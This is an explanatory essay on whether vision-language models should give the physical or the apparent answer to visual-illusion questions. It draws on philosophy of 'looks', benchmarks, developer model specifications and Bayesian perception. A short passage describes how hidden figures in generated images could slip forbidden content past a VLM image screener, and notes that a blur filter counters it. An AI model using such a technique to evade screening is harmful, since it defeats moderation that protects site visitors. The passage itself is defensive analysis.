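Researchers who build illusion tests have made different choices about which answer counts as correct. None of the illusion studies described so far asked people which answer they would want from a model, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from the word "looks", which people use for several purposes.

### Three uses of "looks"

In 1957 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished three uses of words like "looks" and "appears". Brogaard (2014), in *The Phenomenal Use of ‘Look’ and Perceptual Representation*, explains them with examples, including the Müller-Lyer lines.

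In the epistemic use of "looks", the speaker makes a hedged judgement of fact. Someone who hears a flood warning on the radio might say "It looks like we ought to evacuate", meaning they probably ought to. If the station then reports that the warning was a hoax, it no longer looks that way to a rational listener.

In the comparative use, the speaker compares one thing to others, so "x looks like a pig" can mean that x looks the way pigs normally look. The last use, which the philosopher Frank Jackson named the phenomenal use in 1977, describes the visual experience itself. People can describe how things look without believing they are that way. In Chisholm's example, a patient tells an eye doctor that the letters on the chart appear to run together. Both know the letters are separate, so the doctor learns about the patient's eyesight.

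"Which line looks longer?" can be a question of any of these kinds:

| Use | What the questioner wants to know | Answer at first sight | Answer after measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | Which line is probably longer, judging by eye? | The splayed one | Neither |
| Comparative | Which line looks the way the longer of two lines normally looks? | The splayed one | The splayed one |
| Phenomenal | How do the lines look to you? | The splayed one | The splayed one |

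Measuring the lines changes only the epistemic answer. The neutral wording in Watanabe's experiment can be read as a hedged question about length, so a model that answers "the same" hasn't necessarily ignored the word "looks".

Grammar doesn't separate the uses of "look". Brogaard lists a sentence about the Müller-Lyer lines and one about President Obama's re-election that both begin "It looks like", although nobody sees an election result the way they see a line. Breckenridge (2007), in *The Meaning of ‘Look’*, puts "The top line looks longer than the bottom line" in the same class as "John looks as if he is tired", since people use both to describe how things visually appear. But someone who says this about John usually also suspects that he is tired.

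### Whose vision a model reports

A person who says the top line looks longer is normally speaking from experience. To test appearance, Shinozaki and colleagues likewise asked models how the figure "appears subjectively to you", then marked the replies against how the figures look to most people. A VLM could therefore get full marks by predicting what people would answer, even if nothing in its own processing represented one line as longer.

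How a model processes an image can differ from how the image looks to people. In Watanabe's data, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking picked one of the two Jastrow strips as longer, it usually picked the one that people see as shorter. That reply might accurately report the model's own processing, but it is wrong as a prediction about people, provided that the drawing fools them as intended. Chen, by contrast, found that Claude Opus 5.5 hardly ever chose the wrong line itself but predicted that many adults would.

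Philosophers disagree about what a report of experience describes. Jackson argued that people are directly aware only of things that are as they seem. The Müller-Lyer lines seem unequal but are equal, so he concluded that the viewer must be directly aware of mental objects that really are unequal, which he called sense-data. On this view, a VLM could report how the lines look to it only if it had sense-data.

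Critics including Michael Thau, Alex Byrne and Mike Martin deny that "looks" has a separate phenomenal use. On Martin's account, someone who says a half-submerged stick looks bent may just mean that it strikes them the way bent objects normally do. Brogaard replies that this comparison still presupposes a way that bent sticks look, so it doesn't eliminate plain looks.

Researchers can test a version of this comparison on VLMs without settling whether the models have experiences. Equal lines with fins would "look" unequal to a VLM if its vision encoder responded to them much as it does to bare unequal lines. If a probe trained on bare lines consistently overestimated the length of the line with splayed fins, the model would have something like its own illusion to report.

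Most users don't need that information. Shinozaki and colleagues point out that a machine that isn't susceptible to an illusion can still understand what people mean, as long as it knows how the illusion looks to them. "Most people see the top line as longer" is also a better reply than "The top line looks longer to me", because it makes clear whose vision it describes and a user can check it by asking a few people.

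### What people use the answer for

A sighted person looking at a line illusion can already see which line looks longer. If they ask a model anyway, they probably want to know something they can't judge by eye, which favours reporting the actual lengths. They may need that help, since illusions mislead people even when they try to report the facts. But people also ask about pictures for other reasons.

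An engineer who asks whether two lines on a technical drawing are equal wants the physical answer, because a wrong one could lead to a part that doesn't fit. But even for technical drawings, the physical answer isn't always the useful one. An isometric drawing shows an object from one corner without perspective, so a round hole in a face of a cube appears as an oval about 1.73 times as long as it is wide. Someone who asks whether the hole is round wants the scene answer, which is "yes". A model that measured the oval and said "no" would be wrong about the part.

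Medical images are similar. A doctor who asks how wide a nodule is on a chest X-ray wants the width of the nodule itself, which has to be calculated from the width of its shadow. If the X-ray source is 180 centimetres from the detector and the nodule is 18 centimetres in front of the detector, the shadow is 180/162 = 1.11 times as wide as the nodule, so a 20-millimetre shadow means an 18-millimetre nodule. How wide the shadow looks has little use in a diagnosis, and reporting it could reinforce a mistake, because the doctor may see the same illusion. Even the radiology experts whom Wincza and colleagues tested were susceptible to illusions.

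A model should give the apparent answer when an exhibition designer has put one grey panel on a black wall and another on a white wall, and asks whether visitors will see the same grey. The panels may have identical pixel values in the design file, but the one on black will probably look lighter. The designer would also want to know how many visitors will notice the difference, since some illusions affect only a minority. Current models aren't reliable enough for that, judging by the mistakes in the predictions Chen collected.

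Suppose the rings around two equal red circles make one look larger. Someone who says "Make the larger red circle blue" is using size to identify that circle. The request works if the model picks it, while the reply "Neither circle is larger" would be true but useless. It is harder to tell which circle the person means if the circles differ in size and the rings make the smaller one look larger. Someone who has only looked at the picture then means the smaller circle, but someone reading from a list of diameters means the larger one.

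A blind person who asks for a description of a photograph usually needs the scene answer first, because they want to know what was in front of the camera. But the scene answer sometimes leaves out why someone took the picture. In the *IllusionBench* photograph of a man and an enormous beer can, "A man stands with his mouth open behind an ordinary can" is accurate, but the listener wouldn't know why everyone is laughing. "He seems about to drink from a giant can" explains the laughter but is false about the scene. The listener can't check either statement by looking, so the description should include both what the scene contains and how it looks. This argument is based on the purpose of a description, and blind users might have other priorities.

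### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Every ambiguous request raises the same problem for AI developers, and two of them publish general rules for handling it. The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). In the October 2025 version, OpenAI tells models to consider the intent and context of an instruction as well as its literal wording. If the intent is unclear, a model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions and ask for clarification where appropriate. It should also assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions.

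For the Müller-Lyer lines, an answer such as "The top line looks longer, but they are the same length" is robust because it serves the user whichever reading they had in mind. A safe guess is harder to identify, since the safe answer for the engineer is wrong for the exhibition designer.

The same document gives a case in which a plain fact is the wrong reply. OpenAI counts a flat "no" to the question "Is the tooth fairy real?" as a violation, because the user might be a parent with a child listening. Similarly, a teacher who shows a class the Müller-Lyer figure and asks the model aloud which line is longer may want the pupils to choose an answer before anyone mentions that the lines are equal.

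The company that built an application can also provide context. OpenAI ranks developers' instructions above users', so the maker of a tool for checking drawings could tell the model to report measured lengths unless the user clearly wants something else. A general chatbot has no such instruction and has to rely on the conversation.

In August 2026, OpenAI revised these rules to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The question "Which line is longer?" has a false premise if the lines are equal, and a model that names one to fit the question leaves the user's mistake uncorrected.

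A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The revision's subsection "consider context carefully" covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An hour spent on floor plans is good evidence that a user wants measurements.

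In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The illusion question is a small example of such a case, since both replies are true and the wording may not favour either.

Anthropic's guidance supports much the same answer. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Anthropic's models to find the most plausible interpretation of a request, "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so offering only one could be too literal. They also distinguish what a user asks for from the goal behind it. If the engineer wants a part that fits, a model that notices an unequal pair of lines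 elsewhere on the drawing should mention it. Explaining the history of the Müller-Lyer illusion would be interpreting the engineer's question too liberally.

These general rules for behaviour don't allow a model to answer every question about illusion pictures the same way regardless of context, but they aren't evidence about what users want from such pictures.

### Pictures with two valid readings

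The duck-rabbit is bistable, meaning that people can see it as a duck or as a rabbit but not as both at once. Both readings are apparent answers, and neither is a mistake. The physical answer, that the picture consists of a few ink lines, would help almost nobody.

*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) tested twelve models, all now old, on 29 of these pictures. The researchers gave each model a picture with two labels, such as "two faces" and "a vase", and calculated the probability the model assigned to each. Most models gave one label a clearly higher probability. Averaged over the models, "duck" got 61% against the rabbit, and "two faces" got 64% against the vase.

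The models' preferences depended heavily on how the labels were worded. One picture can be seen as a grimacing face or as a beggar. The models gave the face an average of 26% with the original labels and 94% when the researchers replaced the labels with synonyms. The duck rose from 61% to 81%. Rewording the rest of the prompt instead raised the face only to 33% and left the duck at 61%. Part of the synonyms' effect probably comes from the method, because a label's probability depends on how common its words are as well as on how well it fits the picture.

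Preferences also depended on the language model. Some models trained on the same images and captions, but with different language models, had nearly opposite preferences on some of the pictures. Most models' preferences changed little even when the researchers tinted the pictures so strongly that only one colour remained. A model's choice of reading may therefore reveal little about the picture, and a user has no reason to treat that reading as the better one.

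The comparison with people is less informative. People's first reading of the duck-rabbit was the duck 89% of the time. In a picture of a cat and a dog, nobody saw the cat first, while the models gave "cat" 66%. But all the human percentages are multiples of one ninth, so the group may have been tiny. Also, only 11% of first readings of the Necker cube, a wire-frame drawing, were of a cube seen from above, although Panagopoulou and colleagues say that people's experience of seeing cubes from above influences what they see first.

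When the researchers asked for a description of the duck-rabbit, the replies they print all mention a duck or some other bird, and none mentions a rabbit. One adds a rock under the duck. For a blind user, such a description leaves out half of what the picture shows and the reason it is famous. "A drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit" would take only a few more words. A model could write this without seeing the picture both ways itself, as long as it recognises that people can.

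For ambiguous pictures such as the duck-rabbit, "Is it a duck?" and "Does it look like a duck?" deserve the same reply, so the choice between "is" and "looks" doesn't help a model decide how to answer. Other words in the request can show which reading the person means. Someone who asks which way the duck is facing has already chosen the duck, and a model should answer without mentioning the rabbit.

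### Five policies for one picture

A developer could train a model to always give the physical answer, always give the apparent answer, follow the verb in the question, give both answers, or ask the user which one they want. Current models already follow the verb to a large extent, and Mao and colleagues showed that training can teach a model both answers, so all of these policies are feasible.

How well each policy works depends on what users want and how they word their questions. Suppose that 100 people show a model the original Müller-Lyer figure, with the splayed fins on the top line. Seventy want the physical answer, and 60 of them write "is" while ten write "looks" as a hedge. Thirty want the apparent answer, and 20 of them write "looks" while ten write "is", perhaps because they are pointing out a line to someone. These numbers are invented to compare the policies. An error here is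 a reply that leaves out the answer the user wanted.

| Policy | Reply | Errors | Words in the model's replies | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always physical | "They are the same length." | 30 | 500 | 0 |
| Always apparent | "The top one." | 70 | 300 | 0 |
| Follow the verb | Either of the above | 20 | 440 | 0 |
| Give both | "The top line looks longer, but they are the same length." | 0 | 1,100 | 0 |
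| Ask | "Do you mean their actual length or how long they look?" | 0 | 1,540 | 100 |

Following the question's verb is better than always giving the physical answer if fewer people choose a misleading verb than want the apparent answer. In the example, these numbers are 20 and 30. A study could measure both by giving people a purpose and a picture, having them write a question, and then asking them to choose among the possible replies.

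Giving both answers takes 660 more words than following the verb and avoids 20 errors. That is 33 words for each error avoided, or about eight seconds of reading at 240 words a minute. An engineer would gladly spend eight seconds to avoid a wrong measurement, while someone who is only curious about the picture might not mind an occasional error.

Asking users which length they mean is the worst policy for this picture. It prevents no more errors than giving both lengths, takes more words, and makes every user reply before getting an answer. Users can also infer from the question that the actual and apparent lengths may differ, which is most of what they would have learned from an answer that gave both.

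The table assumes that the model knows both answers. If it relies on recall, giving both can be worse than giving one. When an illusion has been altered so that the top line really is longer, the model might say that the top line looks longer but the two are equal, as GPT-4o in effect did with most of Shinozaki and colleagues' fakes. This would wrongly correct a user who had seen the lines correctly. Always giving the apparent answer would do better on that figure, but only because the apparent answer happens to be true there.

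Giving both answers for every picture also becomes tiresome. In most photographs the answers agree, or the difference doesn't matter to anyone, and users don't need to hear that railway lines are really parallel. Askell and colleagues warn against hedging everything, and OpenAI mentions in the Model Spec that even generating text can cost a user time and money. So the policy needs a model that notices when the answers differ. Ullman's results suggest that the leading models of 2024 had difficulty with this.

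None of the five policies covers the picture of the cars, where "is" could refer to size on the page or on the street. A full reply would be that the cars are the same size in the image, but the farthest one would be the largest on a real road. This reply also covers how the cars appear to people.

Some requests also require the model to act, so it can't give both answers. If a user of a drawing program says "Delete the larger red circle" when the two red circles are equal but one looks larger, the model can delete that one and mention that they were equal, since the user can undo the deletion. If the program controls a machine that is about to cut one of two metal discs, the model should ask first. For tasks with real consequences and unclear goals, OpenAI's 2025 rules tell models to err on the side of caution and minimise irreversible harm. Ruining a disc is far worse than interrupting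 the user once.

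## Is human-like seeing alignment or error?

Developers usually test how well a model handles illusions with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Whoever writes the key has to choose one of the defensible answers to each question, and different researchers have made different choices. A model that becomes more like people can therefore score higher on one benchmark and lower on another.

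### What four answer keys reward

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) marks the physical answer as correct. A typical question is whether two orange circles are the same size. The researchers edited many of the pictures to change the right answer, and their strictest score counts a question only if a model gets it right on every version of the picture. GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading model at the time, did so on 31.42% of the questions, and none of the other 14 models reached 16%. However, only 144 of the 1,129 questions concern illusions, and the rest cover subjects such as charts, maps and videos. Guan and colleagues also call a model's misreading of a picture a "visual illusion", which makes an illusion an error by definition.

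*IllusionVQA* often includes people's most likely misreading as one of the wrong options. One picture shows a grid of white cells, five of which look pale yellow, and counting five yellow cells is marked wrong. Three people answered all 435 questions, and their majority answer was right 91.03% of the time. GPT-4V, with four worked examples in its prompt, scored 62.99%.

GPT-4V did better than people on size and colour, however. It got 32 of the 46 size questions right to people's 29, and 19 of the 23 colour questions to their 14. These differences are small, and GPT-4V got only 27 of the size questions right without the worked examples. Still, the results suggest that human perception can be a handicap on this test. People's high total comes largely from other questions, such as whether a drawn object could exist.

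In *Illusory VQA*, Rostamkhani, Ansari and colleagues (2024) count an answer as correct when it matches what people see. They used an image generator to hide digits, clothes, animals or letters in the layout of ordinary scenes. In one picture, a busy city street forms the shape of an elephant. The prompt mentions a possible hidden figure and lists the options, and only "elephant" counts as correct. GPT-4o recognised 34.89% of the pictures in the animal set, while people recognised 93.03% of a sample.

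However, the elephant is present in the pixels as a coarse pattern of light and dark, unlike the extra length people see in the Müller-Lyer line. When Rostamkhani and colleagues blurred the pictures and converted them to greyscale, GPT-4o's score rose to 83.99%, and the score of BLIP-2, an older open model, rose from 32.64% to 93.73%. A model that misses the elephant has missed something the image contains, so even someone who wants only physical answers could call that an error.

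In *Seeing Is Believing*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine the two standards in VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 multiple-choice questions. The right answer is meant to be the "intrinsic truth" of the image. For a still pattern that seems to move, the right answer is evidently that it doesn't move. For a colour-blindness test plate, it is the number that people with normal colour vision see among the dots. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, averaged 69.23%, and people averaged 93.30%.

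People got every motion question right, although many of the patterns presumably appeared to move, so their score measures what they concluded about the picture. But in *IllusionVQA*, people's low colour score seems to reflect what they saw. "Human performance" means something different in the two benchmarks, so a model that copies human perception can't come closer to human performance in both.

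| Benchmark | Counts as correct | Is a report of how the picture looks correct? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HallusionBench* | The physical answer | Not for the original illusions | GPT-4V 31.42%, all other models below 16% |
| *IllusionVQA* | Mostly the physical or scene answer | Often not, on size and colour | GPT-4V 62.99%, people 91.03% |
| *Illusory VQA*, animals | The hidden figure | Yes | GPT-4o 34.89%, people 93.03% |
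| VIA-Bench | The "intrinsic truth" of the image | Yes for hidden numbers, no for apparent motion | Gemini 3 Pro 69.23%, people 93.30% |

### Whether reasoning helps

Hou and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy on VIA-Bench. They tried two reasoning prompts on each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Average accuracy fell by between 0.15 and 0.9 points in three of the four comparisons and rose by about one point in the fourth. Changes this small are weak evidence that reasoning does harm, but they are some evidence against the idea that it would solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before answering even without such a prompt, so its comparisons tested the effect of adding reasoning instructions rather than the effect of reasoning itself.

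Accuracy on some types of question changed more than the averages did. When Hou and colleagues told Qwen to think step by step, its accuracy rose from 79% to 94% on the motion questions but fell from 35% to 28% on finding the odd item in a repetitive pattern. They attribute the improvement to general knowledge that still images don't move. This is plausible, because in their tests GPT-4-Turbo got 88% of the motion questions right without seeing the pictures.

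Prompting models to reason has had mixed results on other benchmarks. In one *IllusionVQA* task, models pick out the impossible object from a pair of drawings. Adding written reasoning to the worked examples raised GPT-4V's score from 46% to 49.7% but lowered Gemini Pro's from 41.8% to 33.9%. In *IllusionBench*, Zhang and colleagues had models say whether there was an illusion and what caused it before describing the picture, and most models became more accurate. That prompt directs the model to check for an illusion, whereas "think step by step" leaves it to reason from its first interpretation of the image.

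### Illusions as by-products of good guesses

Marking an illusion as an error assumes that a better visual system wouldn't have it. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, argue against this assumption for moving patterns. A low-contrast pattern looks slower than a high-contrast one moving at the same speed, which may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. Weiss and colleagues explain the slower appearance as the best estimate of speed, assuming that the eye's measurements are noisy and that slow movement is more common than fast movement.

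An observer who accepts both assumptions shouldn't take a measurement at face value. A high reading could come from a fast object or from a slower one plus noise, and slower objects are more common. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine evidence with prior expectations, gives the best compromise. In one dimension, if both the expected speeds and the noise follow bell curves and the expected speeds centre on zero, it is

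estimate = measurement × prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance describes how widely speeds vary in the world, and the noise variance describes how unreliable the measurement is. Suppose the prior variance is 16 and the eye measures a speed of 10. In clear air, with a noise variance of 4, the estimate is 10 × 16/20 = 8. In fog, with a noise variance of 16, it is 10 × 16/32 = 5. A car in fog therefore seems slower than a car moving at the same speed in clear air.

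The rule is still better on average than trusting the measurement, provided that speeds really are distributed as the observer expects:

| | Clear air | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 4 | 16 |
| Estimate after a measurement of 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Average squared error of the raw measurement | 4 | 16 |
| Average squared error of the estimate | 3.2 | 8 |

This improvement depends on an object's true speed. In fog, the average squared error for an object with a true speed of 2 falls from 16 to 5, but for one with a true speed of 10 it rises from 16 to 29. The rule increases the error only for objects faster than about 6.9, which are roughly one in twelve. Someone who tested the observer only on fast objects in fog would conclude that it was badly designed. Illusion tests are a little like this, because researchers choose figures for which people's usual assumptions fail.

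Weiss and colleagues also explain why a thin rhombus moving sideways appears to move sideways at high contrast but diagonally at low contrast, while a fat rhombus appears to move sideways at both. When a straight edge is seen through a small window, only its motion at right angles to itself is visible, so the visual system has to combine several edges. At low contrast the motion of each edge is less certain, and for the thin rhombus a slower, diagonal motion fits the edges almost as well. Earlier accounts needed different rules for the different cases, but a single formula reproduces them all with one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of expected speeds.

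In a commentary published with the paper, the vision scientists Wilson Geisler and Daniel Kersten wrote that human vision may be closer to optimal than people had believed. But almost any bias is optimal under some prior, and Weiss and colleagues had no direct evidence that their prior matched the speeds of real objects. They set the adjustable number by hand for each experiment, and their basic model also poorly fits how much low contrast slows apparent speed. Testing whether the prior is right requires independent measurements of how things move in the world, which Weiss and colleagues suggest as a next step.

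### Whether the argument applies to a model

Noise in the eye is a poor justification for illusions in a VLM that receives a drawing as a digital file. The file gives each pixel's value exactly, so the noise variance is zero and the formula returns the measurement itself: 10 × 16/(16 + 0) = 10. A model that could use the pixels perfectly would have no reason to see one of two equal lines as longer.

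Real VLMs lose some of this precision. *IllusionVQA* shrank every picture to 512 pixels, so in a picture 3,000 pixels wide, a five-pixel difference between two lines became less than one pixel. The vision encoder then condenses each patch into a vector. Yang and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may develop similar shortcuts because both must extract the most useful information from limited input. That could make some bias reasonable in a model too, but not necessarily the human bias. The eye's uncertainty about speed depends on contrast, for example, while shrinking a picture blurs fine detail at any contrast.

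Exact pixel values don't settle how a scene is lit or how far away things are, so a model still has to use the rest of the scene and assumptions about how scenes usually look. In the checker-shadow picture, a system that reads every pixel exactly should still report that the square in the shadow has lighter paint. That answer would be wrong only if the question were about pixel values.

The Bayesian argument supports human-like answers to some illusions more than others. It applies well to colour under changing light and to the cars on the road. Whether it applies to the Müller-Lyer lines depends on why people see them as unequal. If Gregory was right that the fins suggest the corners of rooms and buildings, there is some reason for a model that interprets depth to respond as people do, but there is no such reason if the cause is the way the eyes move along the lines.

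Even where a model needs a prior, the human one may not suit it. People mostly look at solid objects under natural or indoor light. A VLM also receives screenshots, diagrams, charts and scanned forms, where a flat reading is usually right and an oval is usually not a circle seen at an angle. A sensible prior for a VLM would depend on the kind of picture and would produce weaker depth illusions on line drawings than on photographs.

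The same argument can defend recall when a model can't see the lines well. Because the textbook Müller-Lyer figure has equal lines, "equal" is then a good guess. But the formula gives the prior less weight as the measurement becomes more reliable. If one line is twice as long as the other and the encoder preserves their lengths, a rational observer would notice the difference despite knowing the textbook figure. VIA-Bench contains similar cases, in which models count five fingers on a hand that has six because they rely too much on what is typical. People usually don't make this mistake. They got 87% of those questions right, compared with about 44% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best model on them.

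### Hazard, help or a choice for each use

*IllusionVQA* treats susceptibility to illusions as a weakness to remove. Robots increasingly use VLMs to navigate, and they have to cope with deceptive designs and partly hidden objects. A model used for measurement is also wrong if it reports that one of two equal discs is larger because it looks larger.

Human-like seeing is also a problem in medicine, where a second opinion is useful only if it doesn't repeat the errors of the first. Suppose a doctor misjudges 10% of a set of scans. If a model also misjudges 10%, but independently, both are wrong on 1% of the scans. If the model has the same illusions as the doctor, that figure could be as high as 10%, and the model's agreement would give the doctor false confidence.

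The best reply is that a model can resist illusions and still see poorly. A robot that took every photograph as a flat pattern would never be fooled by false depth, but it couldn't tell a shadow from a hole. Yang and colleagues add an example from medicine. Where a darker region meets a lighter one, people see Mach bands, thin light and dark stripes that aren't in the image. The stripes exaggerate the boundary between tissues and help radiologists notice faint lesions. This doesn't quite show that a model should have the same bias, though, because a program can sharpen the edges in one copy of a scan and take its measurements from another.

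Others think human-like perception helps a model communicate, for example when it has to work out which circle someone means by "the larger red circle". Shinozaki and colleagues reply that a model only needs to know how illusions look to people. This is convincing for famous illusions, which many texts describe. But with an unfamiliar arrangement of shapes, a model that has the illusion could use its own perception, while one that doesn't would have to predict an effect nobody has written about. Having the illusion would help only if the model's biases closely matched people's, and depth estimators show that a network can have human-like biases and still make many errors of its own.

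Hidden figures are a more practical case because, as Rostamkhani and colleagues point out, they could be used to get around ethical rules. If a website uses a VLM to screen images, someone could hide a forbidden image in a landscape, where visitors would see it but the VLM might not detect it. The screening model therefore has to detect whatever people will see. However, the researchers' blur filter is a simple remedy, and it works without making the model's vision more human in any other respect.

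Designers also use illusions on purpose. According to Yang and colleagues, converging road markings make drivers feel they are going faster, so they slow down, and architects use perspective to make small rooms feel larger. A model that advises on such designs has to predict these effects but doesn't have to be subject to them. A self-driving car that misjudged its own speed because of the markings would drive worse.

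Yang and colleagues favour deciding by application. They would preserve biases that help people, such as Mach bands in radiology, and avoid those that mislead, as when a witness misjudges a distance or an advertisement exaggerates a product's size. This seems right but incomplete, for two reasons. First, the same bias can help with one judgement and harm another. The edge effect that reveals a lesion could also distort a judgement of how bright the tissue is. Second, a general-purpose VLM may get a scan, an advertisement and a holiday photograph from the same user, so its developer can't choose one set of biases for all of them.

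The policy is easier to follow if it applies to a model's answers rather than its whole visual system. A model that keeps accurate measurements and can also predict how a picture looks to people could use whichever the task needs. Mao and colleagues' training experiment on colour suggests that one model can learn to give both kinds of answer. A bias in the encoder would be harder to work around, since every later step depends on its output. Later steps could correct a consistent distortion, so the bias matters most if it discards information.

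### Three meanings of alignment

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "alignment", which researchers use for at least three things: matching human perception, including its errors; matching people's sense of which things are similar; and doing what the user wants. Evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, from May 2026, examines how closely image networks match human perception and behaviour. The researchers trained 11 versions of a network that differed only in the balance between two goals. One was to label pictures correctly, and the other was to learn what real pictures look like by assigning them a higher probability than artificial ones. A number α set the balance, from 0 for labels only to 1 for pictures only. Six tests then compared the networks with people, including on which distorted pictures look alike, how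 glossy a surface looks, and which parts of a picture identify an object.

On all six tests, the most human-like network was one trained on a mixture of the two goals. The best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 and was usually 0.5 or 0.6. This clustering near the middle is better evidence that a balance helps than the fact that neither extreme ever won. If each test's winner were chosen at random from the 11 networks, neither extreme would win any of the six tests about 30% of the time, since (9/11)⁶ = 0.30. The network with α = 1 had also never learned to label anything, so it had little chance of winning the tests that required labels.

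The networks are image classifiers, so the result may not hold for VLMs. The result also doesn't show that the most human-like network is the most useful. The researchers warn that human-likeness can reproduce human errors and overconfidence, and that it doesn't guarantee safety or robustness. The best α differed between tests, so no single network was the most human-like on every test.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Müller and Lampinen, 2024) studies visual similarity. A vision network represents each picture as a point in a many-dimensional space, with pictures it treats as similar close together. Researchers can compare this with human judgement by asking for the odd one out of three pictures. Networks often miss what connects things that look different, such as a car and an aeroplane, which are both large metal vehicles. They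 also generally fail to capture how categories nest, such as dogs within mammals and mammals within animals, according to *When AI “thinks” like us* (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences).

The researchers' method, AligNet, adjusts a "teacher" network to fit human judgements and uses it to train others. The aim is partly practical, because vision networks often become much less accurate on pictures unlike those they trained on. Google DeepMind (2025), whose researchers took part, reports that aligned networks were more robust and generalised better.

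So human-like representations can improve performance, but this is not an argument for human-like illusions. A network could learn to group cars with aeroplanes without changing how it compares the lengths of two lines. The improvement may also come from the knowledge in people's judgements rather than from resemblance to people. People's similarity judgements contain information that the networks had missed, but people misjudge the lengths of the Müller-Lyer lines.

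Doing what the user wants requires neither of these in general. The engineer in the previous section doesn't need a model that sees as people do, but the exhibition designer needs one that can at least predict what people see. One of the six tests in the May 2026 paper comes close to the designer's problem, because it compared the spread of a network's answers on ambiguous pictures with the spread of people's. A VLM that matched people in this way on illusions could estimate what share of visitors will notice a difference between the panels.
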